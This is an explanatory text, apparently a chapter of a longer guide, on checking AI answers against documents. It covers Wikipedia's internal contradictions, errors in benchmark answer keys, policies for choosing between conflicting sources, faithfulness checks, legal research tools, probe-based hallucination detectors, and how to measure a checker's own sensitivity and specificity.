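Shared names cause the same problem in documents. Wikipedia's article on the gunmaker John Browning gives 1859 as the birth year of his half-brother Jonathan. Another article covers their father, also a gunmaker named Jonathan Browning, who was born in 1805. A database that identified people by name and trade could easily merge the two Jonathans into one person with two birth years. Semnani and colleagues report that every automatic system they tested often confused people or things with the same name. Giving each person a unique number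 prevents this, provided that whoever assigns the numbers has told the two apart.

Merging can also create a contradiction that isn't in the facts. In another example from Alglave and Cousot, the passport software receives two scans, one clear and one blurred, and stores both as the same thumbnail. If it then records that the clear scan is usable and the blurred one is not, the thumbnail is marked both usable and unusable. Both entries are true, so the software has to keep the scans apart rather than choose between the entries.

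Someone may also change a correct entry later. Most documents have no signature to reveal such a change, and their owners often edit them without notice. A checker can then detect the change by comparing two copies, so it should store a dated copy of each page it relies on. If the page later changes, the copy shows whether the verdict was wrong or the page was different at the time. People can also deliberately add false pages to a document collection for a search to find.

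### How often Wikipedia contradicts itself

Many of the tests described so far use Wikipedia as their record. To estimate how often it contradicts itself, Semnani and colleagues drew 700 facts at random from a copy of the English edition dated 1 November 2024. For each fact, a program called CLAIRE searched the rest of the encyclopedia for conflicting passages, and a language model judged the results. The model flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed 23 of them, which is 3.3% of the 700 (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%).

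The 3.3% figure is a lower bound on contradictions, because CLAIRE can miss some. It doesn't measure how much of Wikipedia is false. When two passages conflict, one of them may well be right, so perhaps half of the statements counted are true. The figure also leaves out false statements that no other page contradicts, such as a wrong date that appears only once in the encyclopedia.

The team also built a collection of 331 contradictions, taken mostly from prominent articles. Of these, 54.7% were numerical, and 23.0% of the total were differences of a single unit, such as one year or one century. Some contradictions are visible only across several pages. In one example, the conflict appears only when three articles are read together. One dates the first decipherable Egyptian sentence to the 28th century BC. Another says the sentence is on a seal from the tomb of Seth-Peribsen, and the third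 dates that seal's text to about 2690 BC, which is in the 27th century.

Contradictions like these affect tests built on Wikipedia. In FEVEROUS, a later dataset in the style of FEVER that also includes tables, 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported conflict with another passage in Wikipedia. One concerns François de Bourbon-Montpensier, who received the duchy of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table of the dukes dates the title's creation to 1492, the year he was born. A checker that finds the table first will return *contradicted* and be marked wrong. Wikipedia also contradicts 4.0% of the answers in AmbigQA, a question set whose answers are supposed to be unique.

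Fact verification usually stops once the checker has found enough evidence for a verdict. Detecting a contradiction means searching past that point, which takes more work and has no natural stopping point. The collection's annotators read an average of 21 passages before accepting a fact as consistent. Automatic detection remains weak. On the more difficult half of the collection, CLAIRE scored 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was more useful as an aid to human editors. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with it than with their usual tools, though the researchers had chosen the articles because they contained several contradictions.

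A list of known contradictions also goes out of date. An earlier dataset, WikiContradict, relied on warning tags that Wikipedia's editors had placed on conflicting passages. The editors had resolved many of the conflicts by the time Semnani and colleagues examined the dataset.

### Wrong answers in question sets

A question set is a small record that stores one answer for each question. Researchers have known for years that these answers contain mistakes. *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* (2021) observes that developers expect errors in training data but usually treat test answers as correct, although both are likely to contain similar errors.

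Bang and colleagues give several examples of questionable stored answers in TruthfulQA. One is that there is no strong scientific evidence that kindergarten is crucial to children's development, a claim disputed in some studies. Another is that no EU country has big reserves of oil, which depends on what counts as big. They don't estimate how many stored answers are wrong. They report that the usual multiple-choice scoring may have marked more than 200 correct responses as errors, about a quarter of the test, but this is a problem with the scoring method. That method compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the offered sentences, which may depend on a sentence's tone.

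SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI. Every question came with web pages from at least two people, which should have caught many mistakes. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) audited the set in *SimpleQA Verified*. They first reduced it to 1,218 questions, mainly by removing near-duplicates and balancing the topics. They then compared the stored answers with the listed pages and with the answers of models that could search the web. They removed 101 questions that were ambiguous or whose sources supported different answers, and 44 whose sources gave numbers too far apart. These 145 questions were 12% of the 1,218.

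The 12% is probably higher than the rate in the original set. When the researchers had to choose which questions to keep, they preferred those that three leading models had all answered wrongly. A model that gives the right answer is always marked wrong when the stored answer is wrong, so this preference raises the share of faulty questions. Suppose 3% of 1,000 stored answers are wrong, and the three models all fail on every one of these but on only 40% of the sound questions. All three then fail on 30 + 388 = 418 questions, of which 7% have a wrong stored answer. After the clean-up, Haas and colleagues again removed questions that all the leading models got right, to keep the test difficult. If any faulty questions remained, that step made them a slightly larger share of the final 1,000.

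Changes to the test alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 4.4 points. The score rose from 54.0 to 56.5 when the researchers removed the 145 questions, and to 58.4 when they replaced exact numbers with acceptable ranges. For example, they accepted any longitude for Lilongwe from 33.7586 to 33.8022.

Answer keys for technical tasks can be much worse. BIRD pairs questions in plain English with the database queries that should answer them. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that 372 of 600 randomly chosen BIRD training examples, or 62%, needed correction. One researcher proposed each correction and a second verified it. A wrong key is especially harmful in training, because the model is rewarded for reproducing the mistake. The tool-use tests described earlier also had keys that contradicted the question.

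Checking every item by hand takes a lot of work, so auditors often use models to choose which ones to examine. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) used four language models to judge the examples in several fact-verification datasets, and five of the researchers then reviewed the suspicious ones. They corrected the wrong labels and moved the ambiguous examples to a separate collection. This is better than forcing a verdict on them, since a claim with two reasonable readings has no single right label.

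With this method, nobody reviews the items that the models did not flag, so errors in them can go unnoticed. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) made this point about its own audit, which also used a program to choose the items, and called its error counts a loose lower bound. If the key contains a common mistake and all four models repeat it, the item will pass. Reviewing a small random sample of the unflagged items by hand would help estimate how many such errors remain.

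### Choosing between sources that disagree

When two sources conflict and nobody can tell which one is wrong, the verdict depends on the conflict policy. Suppose that on 12 March three customers ask the railway's assistant how long before departure they can still return a ticket, and they receive three different answers. The railway has published the following:

- The fare conditions, dated 1 January, give a limit of 24 hours.
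- A notice on its website, dated 10 March, gives 48 hours.
- Leaflets at three stations, printed last autumn, give 2 hours.

| Policy | "24 hours" | "48 hours" | "2 hours" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newest source prevails | contradicted | supported | contradicted |
| The most authoritative source prevails | supported | contradicted | contradicted |
| The majority prevails | contradicted | contradicted | supported |
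| Report the disagreement | sources conflict | sources conflict | sources conflict |

Each of the first three policies counts a different answer as correct, so the railway could make any of those answers look right by choosing the policy after the answer is given.

Preferring the newest source works well for things that change, such as fees and timetables, if the newer source was meant to replace the older one. But a newer notice may only set a temporary rule for one weekend. The date on a web page can also mislead, because it may only be the date of the last spelling correction.

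Which source is authoritative depends on the subject. The fare conditions are the best source for refunds, but not for which train a customer is on. An authoritative source can also be slow to change. If the railway did shorten the refund period on 10 March, the fare conditions may not include the change yet.

A majority is only informative if the sources are independent. If three sources each have a 10% chance of being wrong about a yes-or-no question and their errors are unrelated, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If two of them copied the third, it is wrong 10% of the time. The three leaflets come from one printing, so they should count as a single source, which leaves no majority.

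Reporting the disagreement avoids a false verdict but leaves the customer without an answer. It works best when someone can settle the question, or when a wrong answer would do serious harm. Alglave and Cousot, like AVeriTeC, distinguish a claim that a record both supports and contradicts from one the record doesn't mention. An evaluator should count the two separately, because someone needs to repair the record in the first case and search more widely in the second. The assistant can itself report the disagreement. "The fare conditions give 24 hours, but a notice from 10 March gives 48" contains two claims about the sources, and both are true under every policy in the table.

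Before applying any policy, the checker should confirm that the sources really conflict. Semnani and colleagues list differences that CLAIRE wrongly flagged, including rounded numbers, translated titles and statements about different periods. One Wikipedia article converts the New York subway's 1904 fare of 5 cents to $2 in 2023 money, and another converts it to $1.70. The reviewers did not count this as a contradiction, because the first figure may be rounded. CLAIRE also had trouble with statements about beliefs, such as "Alice believes the Earth is flat" and "Bob believes the Earth is round", which can both be true.

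The railway could combine these rules. For refunds, the checker uses the fare conditions that applied on the day of the message. If the railway has published something newer on the same subject, the checker reports a conflict and passes it to the staff who write the conditions. Here, they might find that the 48-hour limit applied only to a weekend with engineering works. The answer "24 hours" is then *supported* for any other date. The staff should also add the dates of that weekend to the notice and withdraw the leaflets, or the next check will report the same conflict.

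## When the model answers from the same documents used to check it

Retrieval-grounded generation uses documents to produce an answer, which fact verification then checks against documents. Both can use the same collection, and a company may have only one.

If the fare conditions in the railway's collection are out of date, its assistant gives the old rule, and the checker finds the same page and marks the answer *supported*. The check tests faithfulness, meaning agreement with the source, but adds no evidence that the source is true.

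The check is somewhat stronger if the checker runs its own search instead of reusing the passages the model received. Suppose one page correctly dates the town museum's opening to 1974 and another wrongly dates it to 1947. The model's search may return only the wrong page, while the checker's may return both and reveal the conflict. But most search programs rank passages by similarity to the query, so a search for "the museum opened in 1947" tends to return the page with that date first. Leaving out the date makes the other page easier to find.

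### Which errors a faithfulness check catches

The table assumes that the museum opened in 1974 and that the checker sees the same passage as the model.

| Passage gives | Model answers | Faithful | True | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1974 | yes | yes | supported |
| 1974 | 1947 | no | no | contradicted |
| 1974 | 1974, in a former school | only the date | yes | not found for the school |
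| 1947 | 1947 | yes | no | supported |
| 1947 | 1974 | no | yes | contradicted |
| 1947 | 1979 | no | no | contradicted |

The check catches the false answers in the second and last rows, where the model departed from its passage. It misses the false answer in the fourth row, where the model copied the passage's mistake. In the fifth row, the model gave the right date from its training instead of following the passage, so the check rejects a true answer. The verdict in the third row is reasonable, but it flags a true detail about the school.

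A passage can also contain no mistakes and still be wrong for the question. It may describe a different person with the same name, or a rule that no longer applies. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) asked Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, about the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions. Its answer relied on *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022, and cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that describes *Casey* and that no court had overturned. A checker that compared the answer with *Reynolds* would probably have cleared it. The checker would have needed the 2022 decision to find the error.

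Magesh and colleagues therefore score truth and support separately. An answer is correct if it is relevant and contains nothing false. A correct answer is grounded if it cites law that supports it, misgrounded if it cites a source that does not, and ungrounded if it cites nothing. For example, an answer that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is correct, but misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning. The researchers count an answer as a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded. They also require the cited source to be the law that governs the question, so an answer that faithfully repeats an overruled case fails, although it would pass an ordinary faithfulness check.

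### How many shared errors get through

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, each based on one retrieved passage. In 50 cases the passage is wrong, and in 45 of these the model repeats the error. A checker that uses the same passages clears all 45 false answers, however carefully it compares them. If the checker instead uses a second source that contains the same error one time in twenty, it clears about 2 of them (45/20 = 2.25).

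The calculation assumes that the one-in-twenty figure applies to the subjects on which the first source is wrong. A 5% error rate found by sampling the second source at random can replace that figure only if the two sources make mistakes independently. Even then, 5% would be pessimistic for a date, because two independent mistakes will rarely produce the same wrong year.

However, sources often copy one another. A local website may take the museum's opening date from an encyclopedia, and a newspaper may take it from the website. If the second source copied a fifth of its entries from the first, about 11 of the 45 false answers would pass the check. If it copied half, about 24 would. Two sources that misspell a name the same way probably have a common origin.

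A second source also has to cover the subject. If it covers only 60% of the 45 claims, it contradicts about 26, contains the same error on about 1 and does not cover the other 18. The checker still learns that these 18 lack a second source, which is a reason to review them by hand if a mistake would be serious.

Adding more checks on the same passage does not solve the problem. In *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) describe a system of six protective layers from their company, FlowX.AI. They argue that when a search returns a convincing but wrong passage, the model that writes the answer and the model that judges it may both accept a falsehood, but they do not measure how often this happens. To calculate the share of errors that escape, they multiply the shares that the individual layers miss, so two checks that each miss 10% of errors would together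 let through 1%. This holds only if the checks fail independently, and checks that compare an answer with the same wrong passage fail together.

### Legal research tools

Law should suit retrieval well, because courts publish their decisions and legal publishers keep large collections of them. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations by relying on its trusted content. To test such claims, Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly beforehand. They put the questions to three commercial tools between March and May 2024 and scored every answer by hand. In a sample of 48 answers, a fourth scorer who had not seen the first scores agreed with them 85.4% of the time.

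| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

An answer counts as accurate if it is both correct and grounded, and as incomplete if it declines to answer or cites nothing for its main points. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without any documents, so retrieval seems to have helped. But the tools differ from GPT-4 in other ways, and part of the improvement came from answering less often. Nearly half of the complete answers from Ask Practical Law AI contained a hallucination. For that tool and Westlaw's, the researchers found that the answers they did give were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. The rates count whole answers, which puts Westlaw's tool at a disadvantage because its answers averaged 350 words, compared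 with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

A faithfulness check would catch some of the errors. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the view that a bank gets part of its loan money back when it receives the collateral, but the Supreme Court held the opposite in that case. In another answer, the tool credited a court with something only the defendant had said.

A checker might miss other errors if it reads too little of the source. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law that made it a crime to camp on state land without permission, citing *Byrd v. State*. That decision describes the law but also strikes it down. A checker given only the passage describing the law would return *supported*, while one that read the whole decision would find the problem.

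The researchers also found that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect the software adds citations after the model writes the answer and suppresses those to overruled cases. Suppressing these citations leaves the false statements in place and gives readers no source to look up for the claims that most need checking.

These results are an early baseline. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test, and the models behind such products have improved a great deal since 2024.

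### Whether the passages contain enough to answer

A retrieved passage may be accurate, on the right subject and still not answer the question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, define when a model has received enough. Let Q be the question and C the retrieved text. The context is sufficient if and only if

there is an answer A′ that is a plausible answer to Q given the information in C.

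The text "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to determine which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. Text that contradicts itself about the answer is also insufficient.

The definition does not require A′ to be true, because Joren and colleagues wanted a system to be able to test for sufficiency before anybody knows the right answer. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), Google's plainer account of the same work, illustrates the definition with a question that asks which famous laboratory had the room 404 after which the web's "404" error is named. Its sufficient passage places the room at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. But Robert Cailliau, who helped develop the web there, has called the story of the room a myth. The passage is sufficient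 and an answer of "CERN" is faithful to it, even though the premise of the question is false.

Joren and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to label whether passages gave sufficient context to answer a question. It was right on 93% of 115 examples that people had labelled, while a simpler program that searched the text for the known right answer was right on 81%. The team then labelled three sets of questions. In one of them, MuSiQue, where answers require combining several facts, 55.4% of the examples lacked sufficient context even though the passages came with the dataset.

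The models declined less often when given retrieved passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's share fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this decrease is desirable, since a model that has received the answer should give it. The results for Gemma, a smaller model, are more worrying. According to Rashtchian and Juan, it answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no passages and 66.1% with insufficient ones. Questions that a search fails to answer may be harder, which could account for part of the difference, but a passage on the right subject may still encourage a model to guess.

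Withholding every answer that lacks sufficient context would also remove many correct ones. The larger models answered 35 to 62% of such questions correctly, depending on the model and dataset. Sometimes the model had learned the answer in training, and sometimes the passage supplied one missing fact and training supplied the rest. An answer to a yes-or-no question can also be right by chance. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate that its answer was correct, and withheld answers with a low combined score. Compared with using the model's estimate alone, this raised accuracy among the remaining answers by up to about 10 percentage points, but it did not help for Gemma on MuSiQue.

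Newer systems use the sufficiency check to decide whether to search again. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google system in which one model reads the retrieved passages and a draft answer, identifies what is missing and requests another search. One test question asks which of the two most watched American television finales was longer, and by how much. An ordinary search finds the viewing figures for *M\*A\*S\*H* and *Cheers* but may miss the running times. Google's system searches for those separately, finds 150 and 98 minutes, and gives a difference of 52 minutes.

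Google reports that the system answered 90.1% of 824 such questions correctly in June 2026, even when it first had to choose the right collection from four. Google was testing its own product, and a language model graded the answers by comparing them with stored ones. The system did not answer about 80 questions correctly, and the report does not separate false answers from refusals. The repeated searches help when information is missing, but they offer little protection against a wrong passage, because a passage with the wrong running time would also complete the answer.

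*HalluHard*, described earlier, provides independent evidence from 2026. In its tests, web search roughly halved the average error rate of Claude Opus 4.5 and cut that of GPT-5.2 by more than a quarter. Retrieval can therefore remove a large share of errors and still leave many, at least on questions this difficult.

### When a model overrides the evidence

A model can be given the right passage and still answer from what it learned in training. Kourani, Antonov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Knowledge-Driven Hallucination in Large Language Models* using business processes, many of which follow the same pattern in most companies. A sale, for instance, normally starts with a customer's inquiry and ends with an order confirmation.

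The researchers made two altered versions of each of four processes: sales orders, bookings, complaints and internal audits. One version reversed the order of the steps, so that a sale, for example, began with the confirmation and ended with the inquiry. The other kept the structure but shuffled the names of the steps. The researchers prepared each version both as a written description and as an event log condensed into text. They then asked ten language models from 2024 and 2025 to draw a formal diagram of the process from one of these inputs.

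A program scored each diagram by comparing the order of its steps with the standard, reversed and shuffled versions. The researchers counted a clear case of what they call knowledge-driven hallucination when the input was an altered version but the diagram most resembled the standard one. They ran the whole test twice, the second time with a stricter prompt that told the models to ignore their background knowledge and rely only on the input. With ten models, four processes and two altered versions, there are 80 possible cases for each combination of input and prompt.

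| Input | Ordinary prompt | Stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 27 of 80 | 13 of 80 |
| Event log | 20 of 80 | 10 of 80 |

The stricter prompt halved the number of cases, but its effect varied widely between models. OpenAI's o3 reverted to the standard process for three of the four reversed logs with the ordinary prompt, but followed all four logs with the stricter one. Gemini 2.5 Pro reverted on all four with the ordinary prompt and on three with the stricter one. Its diagrams for the sales and complaint logs matched the standard process perfectly under the ordinary prompt. Larger models were not consistently better.

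Kourani and colleagues chose inputs that contradict common sense, so these rates are much higher than one would expect from ordinary documents. A person given a log of sales that began with the confirmation might also suspect that somebody had sorted it backwards, but would probably say so. A diagram of the standard process doesn't show that the log differed from it. The unusual cases are often the ones an analyst wants to find. If the railway's log shows refunds going out before anyone approved them, a diagram with the approval first hides the problem.

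A faithfulness check can catch this kind of error because the input contains the right evidence. It works best when a program compares the order of steps directly. If the checker is another language model that has learned the same pattern for how a sale proceeds, it may miss the same discrepancy.

Telling a model to follow its documents strictly can also produce more false answers when the documents are wrong. In the earlier example, 5 of the 50 answers based on a wrong passage did not repeat it. If the stricter instruction made the model repeat the passage in those 5 cases too, a checker using the same passages would clear 50 false answers instead of 45. The instruction therefore suits documents that are more reliable than the model's memory. This is usually true of a company's own fare conditions but less certain for pages from the open web.

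### Detectors tested on RAGTruth

Researchers often test automatic faithfulness checks on RAGTruth, a public collection of nearly 18,000 responses from six language models. The models answered questions, summarised texts or turned structured records into prose. According to Răduță and colleagues, people marked every stretch of a response that conflicted with the supplied source or had no basis in it. A response with at least one such stretch counts as hallucinated. Of the 2,700 responses set aside for testing, 34.9% are hallucinated.

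These labels compare a response with its source, so they don't show whether the response is true. A response that accurately repeats a false passage counts as supported, and one that adds a true fact from outside the passage counts as unsupported. A detector with a perfect score on RAGTruth could still miss all 45 shared errors in the worked example.

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) describes a detector that uses the internal states of a second model, the observer. Internal states are the long lists of numbers that each layer of a language model uses to represent every token (a word or part of a word) in the text it processes. The observer receives the retrieved passages, the question and the finished response, but generates no text. The detector then works in four steps.

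1. It takes the lists of numbers from a layer near the middle of the observer, for the tokens of the response only.
2. It averages them into one list, with 2,048 to 5,120 numbers depending on the observer.
3. It puts the numbers on a common scale and compresses the list to 512 numbers.
4. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the response contains something unsupported.

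The researchers fitted the weights of this detector, a type called a probe, to 15,090 labelled responses from RAGTruth. Because the observer needs only the text, the probe can check answers from commercial models whose internal states are not public.

The team reports results as AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen unsupported response higher than a randomly chosen supported one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe scored between 0.879 and 0.894 with four different observers, which ranged from 3 billion to 14 billion parameters, so a small model was nearly as good as a large one. When the researchers asked the same four models directly whether the response contained anything unsupported, the scores were only 0.418 to 0.728. They used a single untuned question, and better wording might have raised those scores.

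The headline scores are somewhat inflated. Among the six models that wrote the responses, the share of responses with hallucinations ranges from 9.3% for GPT-4 to 55.8% for Mistral-7B. A detector can therefore gain by recognising a weak model's style, even if it cannot tell that model's good responses from its bad ones. When the researchers tested detection on each model's responses separately, the best probe averaged 0.857 and scored 0.811 on GPT-4's.

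Ranking responses is also easier than deciding which ones to flag. On the two models with hallucination rates near 10%, the probe's F1 score (the combination of precision and recall used earlier for long answers) was about 0.40 at the default threshold. For example, a detector that found 80% of the unsupported responses would get that score if 27% of its flags were right. All six models date from 2023, and current models may make errors that are harder to detect.

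The responses used for fitting and testing were annotated under the same rules, so part of the score may come from learning those rules. Rathmayr and colleagues checked this by applying the already fitted probe to another collection, HaluEval. The probe scored 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering but only 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries. A company using the probe on its documents would need some labelled examples of its own, at least to choose the threshold.

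A year before Rathmayr and colleagues' study, *A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) had already probed a model other than the one that wrote the response, though Rathmayr and colleagues write that they know of no earlier work that does this. The 2025 probe used the observer's numbers at the final full stop instead of an average over the response, and it scored an F1 of 0.97 and 0.99 on two sets of news summaries. These scores are probably not comparable with those on RAGTruth, because the researchers had asked a language model to write the false summaries by planting a detail. The probe scored 0.75 on stories whose last sentence contradicts the beginning, such as one in which a bald character goes for a haircut. The later study's main advance is to test the idea on responses containing errors that nobody had asked a model to make.

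A much simpler method is to search the source for the values in the response. Răduță and colleagues built a program that looks for exact and near matches and checks whether sums add up. It scored an AUROC of 0.640 on the RAGTruth test responses. It scored 0.575 on summaries and 0.569 on answers to questions, only a little better than chance, because a response can rearrange the right names and numbers into a false sentence. Two language models used as judges did far better on the same responses, with 0.846 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.843 for GPT-5.4-mini. Averaging a judge's score with the program's made the result slightly worse.

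For prose written from structured records, value matching only weakly separates hallucinated responses from the rest, with an AUROC of 0.667. The FlowX.AI team calls it a strong method for this kind of prose, where its F1 score was 0.776. F1 is less informative here because 64.3% of the responses are hallucinated, so a program that flagged every response would score 0.783.

Value matching is better suited to checking single fields copied from a document. In the company's example, an invoice totals €1,234.56 and the model reports €1,243.56. The program gives the correct amount a confidence of 1.00 and the wrong one about 0.30, because it cannot find the wrong amount next to the words "Total Due". If whoever typed the invoice had swapped the digits, the wrong total would match the document and score 1.00. Adding up the individual items would still reveal the mistake, because that compares two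 parts of the invoice with each other.

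## Measuring the checker's own errors

A checker can pass a false claim or flag a true one. Sensitivity is the share of false claims it flags, and specificity is the share of true claims it passes. A checker that flagged everything would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%, so neither number means much without the other. The evaluator must decide beforehand whether a verdict of *not found* counts as a flag.

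### Why many flags are wrong

Suppose that the railway's checker has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 96%, and that 5% of the assistant's claims are false. Out of 1,000 claims, the checker produces these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| True claims | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| All claims | 83 | 917 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 83 flags, or 54%, are right. The checker rarely flags a true claim, but there are 19 times as many true claims as false ones. If f is the share of claims that are false,

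P(false | flagged) = sensitivity × f / (sensitivity × f + (1 − specificity) × (1 − f)).

In a test where half the claims are false, 96% of the same checker's flags would be right. If the railway improved its assistant until only 1% of claims were false, only 19% of the flags would be right. Staff who review the flags might conclude that the checker had become worse, although only the assistant had changed.

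When few claims are false, the share of flags that are correct depends more on specificity than on sensitivity. In the example, raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% would make 57% of the flags correct, while raising specificity from 96% to 99% would make 83% correct. Few of the claims that pass are false already, at 5 in 917.

### How labels change the result

To measure either number, someone has to establish which test claims are false. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) examines how researchers do this when they test hallucination detectors. A model answers questions from a public dataset that includes a short reference answer to each. A program or another model then compares each of the model's answers with the reference and labels it as hallucinated or not. The researchers score detectors against these labels.

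Suppose the reference answer for the capital of France is "Paris" and the model adds a true detail about the city. Only a faithfulness standard counts that answer as hallucinated. An answer that adds a false detail, such as "Paris, founded in 1887", also fails a standard of factual correctness.

The team took 300 questions from three sets and had three small open models answer each. One person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, consulting outside sources where the reference was not enough, and found errors in 401. A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed on 90.3%. The team then compared the first person's labels with automatic ones. It told language-model judges either to flag anything the reference did not support or to flag only contradictions and false details. The percentages below come from adding up the paper's error counts.

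| Automatic labeller | What it flags | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | unsupported content | 99% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | false content | 88% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | unsupported content | 89% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | false content | 86% | 89% |
| Llama-3-8B | unsupported content | 73% | 57% |
| Llama-3-8B | false content | 35% | 95% |
| Entailment model | content the reference does not imply | 99% | 6% |
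| Word overlap (ROUGE-L) | answers with little overlap | 51% | 87% |

GPT-5.4 flagged 381 of the 499 correct answers with the first instruction and 76 with the second. Opus 4.7's results changed much less, and the team could not explain why two strong models responded so differently to the same instruction. The second instruction was also longer, so the team tested a short version with another judge, GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini agreed with the human labels almost as well with the short version as with the long one, which suggests that the standard mattered more than the amount of guidance.

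With the second instruction, Llama-3-8B went from flagging too much to missing most errors, even though it had applied that instruction correctly to all six simple practice cases. Passing a few easy examples is therefore poor evidence that a judge will be accurate on real answers.

Labels that count extra true details as hallucinations can reverse a ranking of detectors. Suppose a test has 60 short correct answers, 20 correct answers with extra true details, and 20 false answers. Detector A flags 18 of the false answers and nothing else. Detector B reacts to length and flags 12 of the false answers and all 20 detailed ones. If only the false answers are labeled as hallucinated, A catches 90% of them and B catches 60%. Labeling the detailed answers as hallucinated too changes these rates to 45% for A and 80% for B.

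Valjakka and colleagues did not rank detectors, but they cite two 2025 studies that found such distortions. They also list the rules for judging answers in well-known detector papers. In one paper, an answer counted as correct if its ROUGE-L overlap with the reference exceeded 0.3, while in others the threshold was 0.5, so the same answer could be labeled correct in one paper and hallucinated in another.

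Most of the human labels come from one person, so they have limits too. The three best judges disagreed with that person on 4 to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18 to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Anyone who tests a checker only on short answers could therefore badly underestimate its errors on long ones.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Writing false claims on purpose avoids most arguments about labels, because the writer knows which claims are false. HaluEval, one of the collections used to test the probes described earlier, contains answers that ChatGPT wrote when instructed to make them plausible but wrong. But the checker's measured sensitivity then depends on which errors the writer plants.

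For example, the railway's checker might catch 95% of invented bookings but only 40% of outdated fare rules. If 80% of the planted errors are invented bookings and the rest are outdated rules, its measured sensitivity is 84%. If the assistant makes the two errors in the opposite proportions, the checker catches only 51% of its errors in use.

Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, built a test called AuthenHallu from conversations that people had with language models for their own purposes. They chose 400 conversations, each with two questions and two answers, from a public collection of a million. Annotators read all 800 answers and labelled 251 (31.4%) as hallucinated.

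Of these 251 answers, 157 conflicted with facts about the world. Another 85 conflicted with the user's request, as when a user asked how to make a drug and the model described what the drug was. Every claim in such an answer can be true, in which case a check against records would pass it. The other nine contradicted themselves or the conversation. In one, the model used nonsensical algebra to work out the price of a bat but still got the right answer, 50 cents. A checker that compared only the final number with an answer key would have missed the error. Someone planting wrong facts would be unlikely to produce either of these last two kinds of error.

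Six open models then tried to detect the hallucinated answers without looking anything up. The best overall, Qwen-3-32B, found 64.5% of them, and 63.3% of its flags were right. Its specificity, calculated from these figures, was about 83%. If only 5% of answers were hallucinated and its detection rate and specificity stayed the same, about 17% of its flags would be right. Majority votes among several models did not improve on Qwen's overall score, probably because the models tended to make the same mistakes.

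Ren and colleagues did not run these detectors on planted errors, so their study does not measure how much easier planted errors are to detect. They kept only English conversations with exactly two exchanges and left out topics such as stories and code, so their sample is less natural than the name suggests. The conversations date from 2023, so the 31.4% does not describe current models. The three annotators who shared the first half of the work had a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.591, and one of them labelled the second half alone. The labels are uncertain enough that even a perfect checker would appear to make mistakes.

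### Estimating the true error rate

Once the railway has measured its checker's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct the share of claims that the checker flags. Let θ be the true share of false claims and p the flagged share. The flags consist of the false claims that the checker catches and the true claims that it flags by mistake:

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

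θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If the checker flags 10% of a month's claims, the estimate is (0.10 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.06 / 0.86, or 7.0%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula for model judges and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

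The correction adjusts the overall rate but not the individual verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a model judge to decide whether recommended products existed in a shop's catalogue. On the labelled items, the judge made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other. These partly cancelled, so the overall rate was off by 4 percentage points, but the judge got 24 items wrong, three times the net error of 8.

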